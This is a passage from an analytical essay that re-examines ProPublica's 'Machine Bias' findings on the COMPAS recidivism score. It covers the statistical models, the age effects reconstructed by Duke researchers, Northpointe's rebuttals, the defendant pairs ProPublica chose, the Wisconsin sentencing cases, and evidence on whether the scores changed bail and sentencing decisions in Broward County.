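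Whether those inputs are unfair is a separate question. If they raised Black defendants' scores without helping to predict rearrest, Black defendants would be rearrested less often than white defendants with the same score. Flores and colleagues found no sign of this, but their test can't detect unfairness that comes from biased arrests. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a score can predict Black defendants' arrests correctly and still exaggerate their criminal conduct.

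The kind of evidence that is missing for race is available for sex. In ProPublica's regression, women were 19 percent more likely than otherwise similar men to get a higher-risk score (again for the baseline defendant). In the model by Flores and colleagues, women's odds of rearrest were 39 percent lower than those of men with the same age and score. ProPublica also compared rearrest rates directly and found that 47.5 percent of women with high scores were rearrested within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of men with high scores. Both methods indicate that COMPAS overstated women's risk. Northpointe sold a separate version of the test for women, which Broward did not use.

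### ProPublica's survival model

ProPublica also added race to its survival model, which compares how quickly people are rearrested, and included an interaction term so that the effect of a high or medium score could differ between races. High-scoring white defendants were rearrested at 3.61 times the rate of low-scoring white defendants, while the ratio for Black defendants was 2.99. ProPublica concluded that the score was "performing differently among racial subgroups."

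The p-value for this difference was 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the score worked equally well for both races, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 6 percent of the time. Flores and colleagues argued that the threshold should be much stricter, such as 0.001, for a sample of over 10,000 people. They also said that the size of the difference matters more than its significance. For the violence score, ProPublica found no significant difference of this kind.

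Even if the difference is real, it does little for ProPublica's case. The model's coefficients give these rates of rearrest, with low-scoring white defendants set at 1:

| Score | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| Medium | 2.32 | 2.58 |
| High | 3.61 | 3.95 |

The rearrest rate rises less between low and high scores for Black defendants than for white defendants, mainly because Black defendants with low scores were rearrested more often than white defendants with low scores. Black defendants had the higher rate in each score band. ProPublica nevertheless told Northpointe that, after correcting for factors such as age and prior crimes, "black defendants with higher scores were less risky than comparable white defendants." The published survival model does not correct for those factors, and it estimates that Black defendants with higher scores were riskier than white defendants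 with higher scores.

### Age bands and missing answers

In the most detailed attempt to explain the remaining gap, *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Duke University researchers Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tried to reconstruct how COMPAS uses age. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives a formula in which the score falls by a fixed amount for each year of age. The researchers looked at the lowest raw score (the number that is converted to the 1 to 10 score) at each age. The people with these scores mostly had no earlier record, so they should have differed in almost nothing but age. Under the guide's formula, their scores would lie on a straight line. They lie on a curve that falls by 0.056 points a year up to about age 33, by 0.033 up to about 50, and by 0.021 after that.

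In a 2018 preprint with the same title, Rudin, Wang and Coker mistakenly criticized ProPublica for assuming a linear effect of age. ProPublica's table has no linear term for age, only the three bands. The published article corrects the error and instead criticizes the bands as too broad to follow the curve.

The corrected criticism is a good one, because ProPublica's regression treats all defendants aged 25 to 45 as equally old. The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. On the reconstructed curve, a 27-year-old's raw score is 0.34 points higher than a 33-year-old's because of age alone, and the regression would attribute some of that difference to race.

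It is unclear how far the coefficient for being Black would fall if ProPublica's regression used exact ages instead of three age bands. Rudin and colleagues repeated the regression on their own version of the data and got a slightly larger coefficient, 0.521, but they kept the three bands. They also subtracted the age curve from each person's raw score, then tried to predict what was left from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error only from 0.573 to 0.562 in a linear model, and from 0.521 to 0.506 in their most accurate model. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

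This conclusion is stronger than the numbers support. When individual scores vary a lot, a small gain in accuracy can correspond to a noticeable average difference. Because about half of the defendants are Black, the improvement in the linear model corresponds to an average gap of roughly 0.2 points, about the same as the effect of a four-year age difference for someone in their twenties.

The missing questionnaire answers are the larger obstacle. According to the company's documentation, the general score draws on scales for criminal involvement, education and work, and substance abuse. Rudin and colleagues had all four items on criminal involvement but none of the 12 on education and work or the 10 on substance abuse. They expected the two missing scales to be closely correlated with race. If so, the answers could account for much of the remaining gap. People would still disagree about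 whether a jail should count a defendant's trouble finding work against them.

Rudin and colleagues also used age to challenge the unequal error rates. They tested a rule that predicts rearrest only for people aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, about half the gap in COMPAS. They argued that by controlling for age and criminal history, ProPublica implied that a score based only on those two factors would be fair, in which case unequal error rates would not be evidence of bias. But a reporter can control for age to find out where a gap comes from without accepting that the gap is fair.

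### Northpointe's answer

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replying for Northpointe in the same journal, said that Rudin, Wang and Coker had mistaken "a clearly informal description" for a full technical account, and that the guide was not the place to discuss how the model transforms its variables. Rudin and colleagues quoted this reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) and responded, "It is an equation!" They took the reply as a sign that COMPAS does transform age, as they had conjectured. That would support their case against ProPublica's age bands, but it doesn't show how large the error is.

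Two of the company's other objections are stronger. Jackson and Mendoza pointed out that when Rudin and colleagues compared models with and without age, they always left in age at first arrest, which is closely related to current age. Rudin and colleagues replied that they could not find any separate effect of age at first arrest. The company also said that COMPAS counts arrests, while the researchers had counted charges. When the researchers switched to arrests, they found a clearer relationship between the score and criminal history. This weakens their article's surprising claim that the score depends only slightly on a person's record.

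Jackson and Mendoza added that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to the risk variables and the scoring process. Rudin and colleagues objected that the person being scored does not. With its access, the Broward sheriff's office could trace the remaining gap to particular answers on the questionnaire, which ProPublica and the Duke researchers could not do.

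## What do the people in the story show?

"Machine Bias" opens with two arrests. In spring 2014 Brisha Borden and her friend Sade Jones, both 18 and Black, picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, together worth $80, in Coral Springs, a suburb of Fort Lauderdale, and tried to ride them. A woman ran after them, shouting that the things belonged to her child. Borden and Jones dropped the bicycle and scooter and walked away, but a neighbor had already called the police, who arrested both for burglary and petty theft.

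The previous summer, the police had arrested Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man, for shoplifting $86.35 worth of tools from a Home Depot. Prater had served five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, and had faced another armed robbery charge. Borden had only juvenile misdemeanors on her record. Yet COMPAS scored Borden 8, or high risk, and Prater 3, or low risk. "Machine Bias" says the algorithm got it "exactly backward," because when the story appeared in 2016, Borden had no new charges and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse and stealing thousands of dollars' worth of electronics.

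The captions in the article present this pair and three others. In each, a white defendant with a low score appears next to a Black defendant whom the police had arrested for something similar:

| Arrest | Defendant | Earlier offenses | Score | Later offenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petty theft | Vernon Prater | 2 armed robberies, 1 attempted armed robbery | 3 | 1 grand theft |
| | Brisha Borden | 4 juvenile misdemeanors | 8 | None |
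| Drug possession | Dylan Fugett | 1 attempted burglary | 3 | 3 drug possessions |
| | Bernard Parker | 1 resisting arrest without violence | 10 | None |
| Drunk driving | Gregory Lugo | 3 drunk driving offenses, 1 battery | 1 | 1 domestic violence battery |
| | Mallory Williams | 2 misdemeanors | 6 | None |
| Shoplifting | James Rivelli | 1 aggravated assault, 1 grand theft, 1 petty theft, 1 drug trafficking | 3 | 1 grand theft |
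| | Robert Cannon | 1 petty theft | 6 | None |

Williams and Cannon had medium scores, so they count as errors only if a medium score is a prediction of rearrest, which Northpointe disputed.

### How much a pair can prove

The reporters knew how each case had turned out when they chose these people. The 805 Black defendants wrongly scored as higher risk and the 461 white defendants wrongly scored as low risk could form about 371,000 pairs like Borden and Prater. The same data could form about 186,000 pairs of the opposite kind, in which a Black defendant with a low score was rearrested and a white defendant with a higher-risk score was not. A reporter could have used examples from that group to argue the reverse. ProPublica's examples represent the more common pattern, but a reader can learn that only from the full counts.

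A single outcome also can't show that a score was wrong. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp calculated that about 25 percent of Black defendants with high scores were not rearrested, and about 29 percent of white defendants with low scores were. If one person is drawn at random from each group, there is about a 7 percent chance that the Black defendant was not rearrested and the white defendant was. Some pairs like this will therefore occur even when a score means the same thing for both races.

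Comparing Borden and Prater is a poor test of the effect of race because COMPAS weighs age heavily and they are 23 years apart. On the age curve that Rudin and colleagues reconstructed, an 18-year-old's raw score is about 1.1 points higher than a 41-year-old's before other factors are counted. ProPublica's regression predicts a 62 percent chance of a higher-risk score for a Black woman under 25 with a felony charge, no prior offenses and no later arrest. The chance is 50 percent for a white woman of the same age group and record, and 30 percent for a Black woman between 25 and 45 with the same record. Jones, who had never been arrested before, still got a medium score.

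Fugett and Parker are better matched. Each had one earlier offense, and the police had arrested both for possessing drugs, in Fugett's case cocaine and marijuana. Yet Parker received the highest possible score, seven points above Fugett's. This pair's scores are the hardest to explain from the captions, but the captions leave out the men's ages and questionnaire answers, either of which could account for much of the difference.

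Some of the low scores may have been clerical mistakes. Rivelli, who was 54, had stolen seven boxes of tooth-whitening strips from a CVS. Less than a year later he faced two felony counts for shoplifting about $1,000 worth of tools. He told the reporters his low score surprised him because he had spent five years in a Massachusetts state prison. "I guess they don't count that here in Broward County," he said, but the assessment is supposed to include criminal records from the whole country.

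Rudin and colleagues found other Broward defendants whose scores seemed too low for their records. One man had the lowest possible violence score despite 15 charges on his record, including attempted first-degree murder. He was later charged with kidnapping and armed sexual battery. The researchers could not tell whether such scores came from typing errors, missing records or the formula itself. They pointed out that if staff got even 1 percent of the entries wrong, a questionnaire with more than 100 questions would usually contain a mistake. Such mistakes would be a good reason to distrust individual scores. They would show racial bias only if they lowered white defendants' scores more often than Black defendants', which nobody has tested.

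### Two sentences in Wisconsin

The article's clearest evidence that a score led to someone spending more time in prison comes from Wisconsin, where judges saw COMPAS scores at sentencing. ProPublica's data did not cover Wisconsin, so its error rates do not apply there. The two Wisconsin cases also provide no evidence about race, because the reporters did not compare either man with a defendant of another race.

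Paul Zilly, a 48-year-old construction worker, had stolen a push lawnmower and some tools. He had long struggled with methamphetamine and relapsed in 2012 while trying to recover with a pastor's help. The prosecutor recommended a year in county jail followed by supervision, and Zilly's lawyer agreed to the deal. But Zilly's scores put him at high risk of violent crime and medium risk of reoffending in general. At the sentencing hearing in Barron County in February 2013, Judge James Babler called the assessment "about as bad as it could be," rejected the deal, and sentenced Zilly to two years in state prison and three years of supervision.

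A public defender appealed and called Tim Brennan, who helped create COMPAS, as a witness. Brennan testified that he had not designed it for sentencing, though he had "gradually softened" on the idea, and that he did not like basing a decision on COMPAS alone. In November 2013, Judge Babler cut the prison term to 18 months. He said he would probably have given that sentence originally if he had not had COMPAS.

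Judges rarely say how much a score changed a sentence, but by Babler's account this one added six months. The score does not explain the whole difference between the plea deal and the original sentence, because Babler would apparently have gone beyond the recommended year without it. Angwin and colleagues go too far when they compare Zilly's case to a judge giving the maximum sentence for a COMPAS score of 10. Zilly's general score was only medium, and they do not report that two years was the maximum.

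Wisconsin judges were supposed to use the scores mainly to decide who was suitable for probation or treatment. Mark Boessenecker, a California judge who trains other judges, explained why a score is a bad guide to punishment. He said a man who molests a child every day might be rated low risk because he has a job, while a drunk man is rated high risk because he is homeless.

Eric Loomis challenged the use of his COMPAS score in sentencing before the Wisconsin Supreme Court. He had faced charges in La Crosse County of driving a stolen vehicle and fleeing from the police. In August 2013 Judge Scott Horne said that COMPAS had identified him as "at high risk to the community" and sentenced him, according to Angwin and colleagues, to eight years and six months in prison. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process because he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula,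 the score was based on the behavior of groups rather than on him as an individual, and it took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in July 2016, in *State v. Loomis*. It accepted that Horne had other reasons for the sentence and would have imposed the same one without the score. The court let judges continue to see the scores, but not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required any presentence report with a COMPAS score to include a written warning to the judge that, among other things, the formula is secret, Wisconsin had not completed its own validation study, and some studies had raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.

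For the last point, the court cited ProPublica's analysis, which was less than two months old, and noted that Northpointe disputed it. The court used the report cautiously, treating the Florida figures as a reason for concern without assuming that scores in Wisconsin had the same error rates. But judges can't tell from the warning how far to discount a score. In 2017 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which The Christian Science Monitor's *Artificial intelligence plays budding role in courtroom bail decisions* describes as a challenge to the use of gender in the assessment.

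### Did the scores change decisions in Broward?

The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) says ProPublica's examples show that high scores exposed Black defendants to high bail, pretrial detention or longer sentences. It also says the reporters concluded that COMPAS had led to racial bias in pretrial decisions in Broward County. ProPublica's article does not establish this. The longer sentences were in Wisconsin, and the article describes bail for only two Broward defendants, Borden and Jones.

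The recommended bond for the two women was $0. Judge John Hurley raised it to $1,000 each, though he told the reporters that he often released first-time or low-level offenders without bond. The women spent two nights in the same jail cell. Hurley did not remember the case and could not say whether the scores had influenced him. He set the same bond for Borden, who had a high score and a juvenile record, as for Jones, who had a medium score and no record. If he did look at the scores, the difference between medium and high does not seem to have mattered to him.

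The burglary charge is another possible explanation. Hurley said he considered the type of crime, along with the person's record, local ties and history of missing court. A review of research on risk scores in court (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi 2026, *Man and Machine*) describes a study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in which judges making bail decisions tended to treat low-risk people as high-risk when the current charge was serious. Burglary is a serious charge, even when it involves a child's bicycle. The charge also had lasting effects unrelated to COMPAS. Jones completed probation and got the felony reduced to misdemeanor trespassing, but she told the reporters that McDonald's and a dollar store had turned her down because of her background.

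The slight correlation ProPublica found between higher scores and longer detention doesn't show whether the scores caused the longer detention. Apart from the problem of poverty, people with high scores often have long records, which judges would consider even if they never saw a score. In a 2018 study of ProPublica's data, the economist Bo Cowgill used a better method, comparing defendants whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoffs between low, medium and high. These defendants should be nearly alike except for their labels, so if detention changes abruptly at a cutoff, the label is probably the cause.

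*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* reports that Cowgill found a non-trivial effect at these lines. This is evidence that the labels affected what happened to some defendants, regardless of what Hurley remembered. But it is unclear whether Cowgill corrected the error in the two-year file, which kept some people only because they were rearrested. The error could distort a study of detention, because people who spend longer in jail have less time to be rearrested, so they are more likely to be missing from the file.

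The sheriff's office told ProPublica that it did not think the risk factors had "any bearing on a sentence." But in *Algorithms in Judges’ Hands*, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues compared more than ten thousand court records from before and after Broward adopted COMPAS and found a connection with sentencing. People with low scores were much less likely to be sentenced to confinement than comparable people had been before, and people with high scores were much more likely. Overall, confinement fell for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them grew because their scores differed.

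The two accounts might be compatible. A score could influence a sentence indirectly, for example if it keeps someone in jail before trial and that person then pleads guilty to get the case over with. The comparison also spans several years, and other changes in the county during that time could have affected sentences. Bahl and colleagues present their results as "potential associations". If COMPAS was the cause, it reduced the number of people locked up, which was part of why the sheriff's office bought it, but it also widened the racial gap.

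Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The first randomized field trial tested a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment. Judges followed its recommendations about 70 percent of the time, but their rates of false positives and false negatives for new offenses did not differ significantly from those of judges who had no recommendations. In Virginia, a sentencing tool influenced judges less over time, much as Hurley said had happened with him. The scores could still have mattered in Broward after a judge released someone, since they also guided supervision.

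David Scharf, who ran community programs for the sheriff's office, told ProPublica in 2016 that the county would look at its findings "up close." It is unclear what that review led to, or whether Broward still uses COMPAS.
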